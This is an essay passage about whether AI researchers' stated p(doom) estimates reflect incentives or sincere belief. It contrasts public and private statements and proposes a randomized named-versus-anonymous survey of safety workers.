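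In Palisade's interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk, as SMARTmania reports. His answer suggests that incentives in these companies might favor the belief that one's work helps, since an employee who holds it can comfortably keep both a p(doom) of 10% and a good salary. Surveys of p(doom) don't measure this belief. People who lose it are likely to resign, so selection would also make it nearly universal among those who remain.

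### Names and anonymity

If people adjust what they say to please an audience, their private answers should differ from their public ones. Coxon claimed that they do in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate their leaders' worry, whereas the marketing theory predicts that they overstate it.

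This evidence is second-hand, however, and people may also adjust what they say in private to suit the listener. An executive talking to a frightened employee, for example, may have reasons to sound frightened. Anonymous surveys avoid this problem, but Bensinger's and the earlier ones support different conclusions.

If researchers gave the same risk estimates anonymously as under their own names, that would rule out people saying one thing and thinking another. It would not rule out incentive-driven belief, because a researcher who has talked herself into sincerely believing the risk is 30% will write 30% on an anonymous form. If the two sets of answers differed, that would show that people tailor their public answers, but the anonymous answers could still be biased.

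A better version would ask a random half of safety workers for a named estimate and the other half for an anonymous one, using exactly the same wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, switching from percentages to odds cut the estimated risk of extinction from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly thought about the question before, but even a small effect could obscure the difference between named and anonymous answers.
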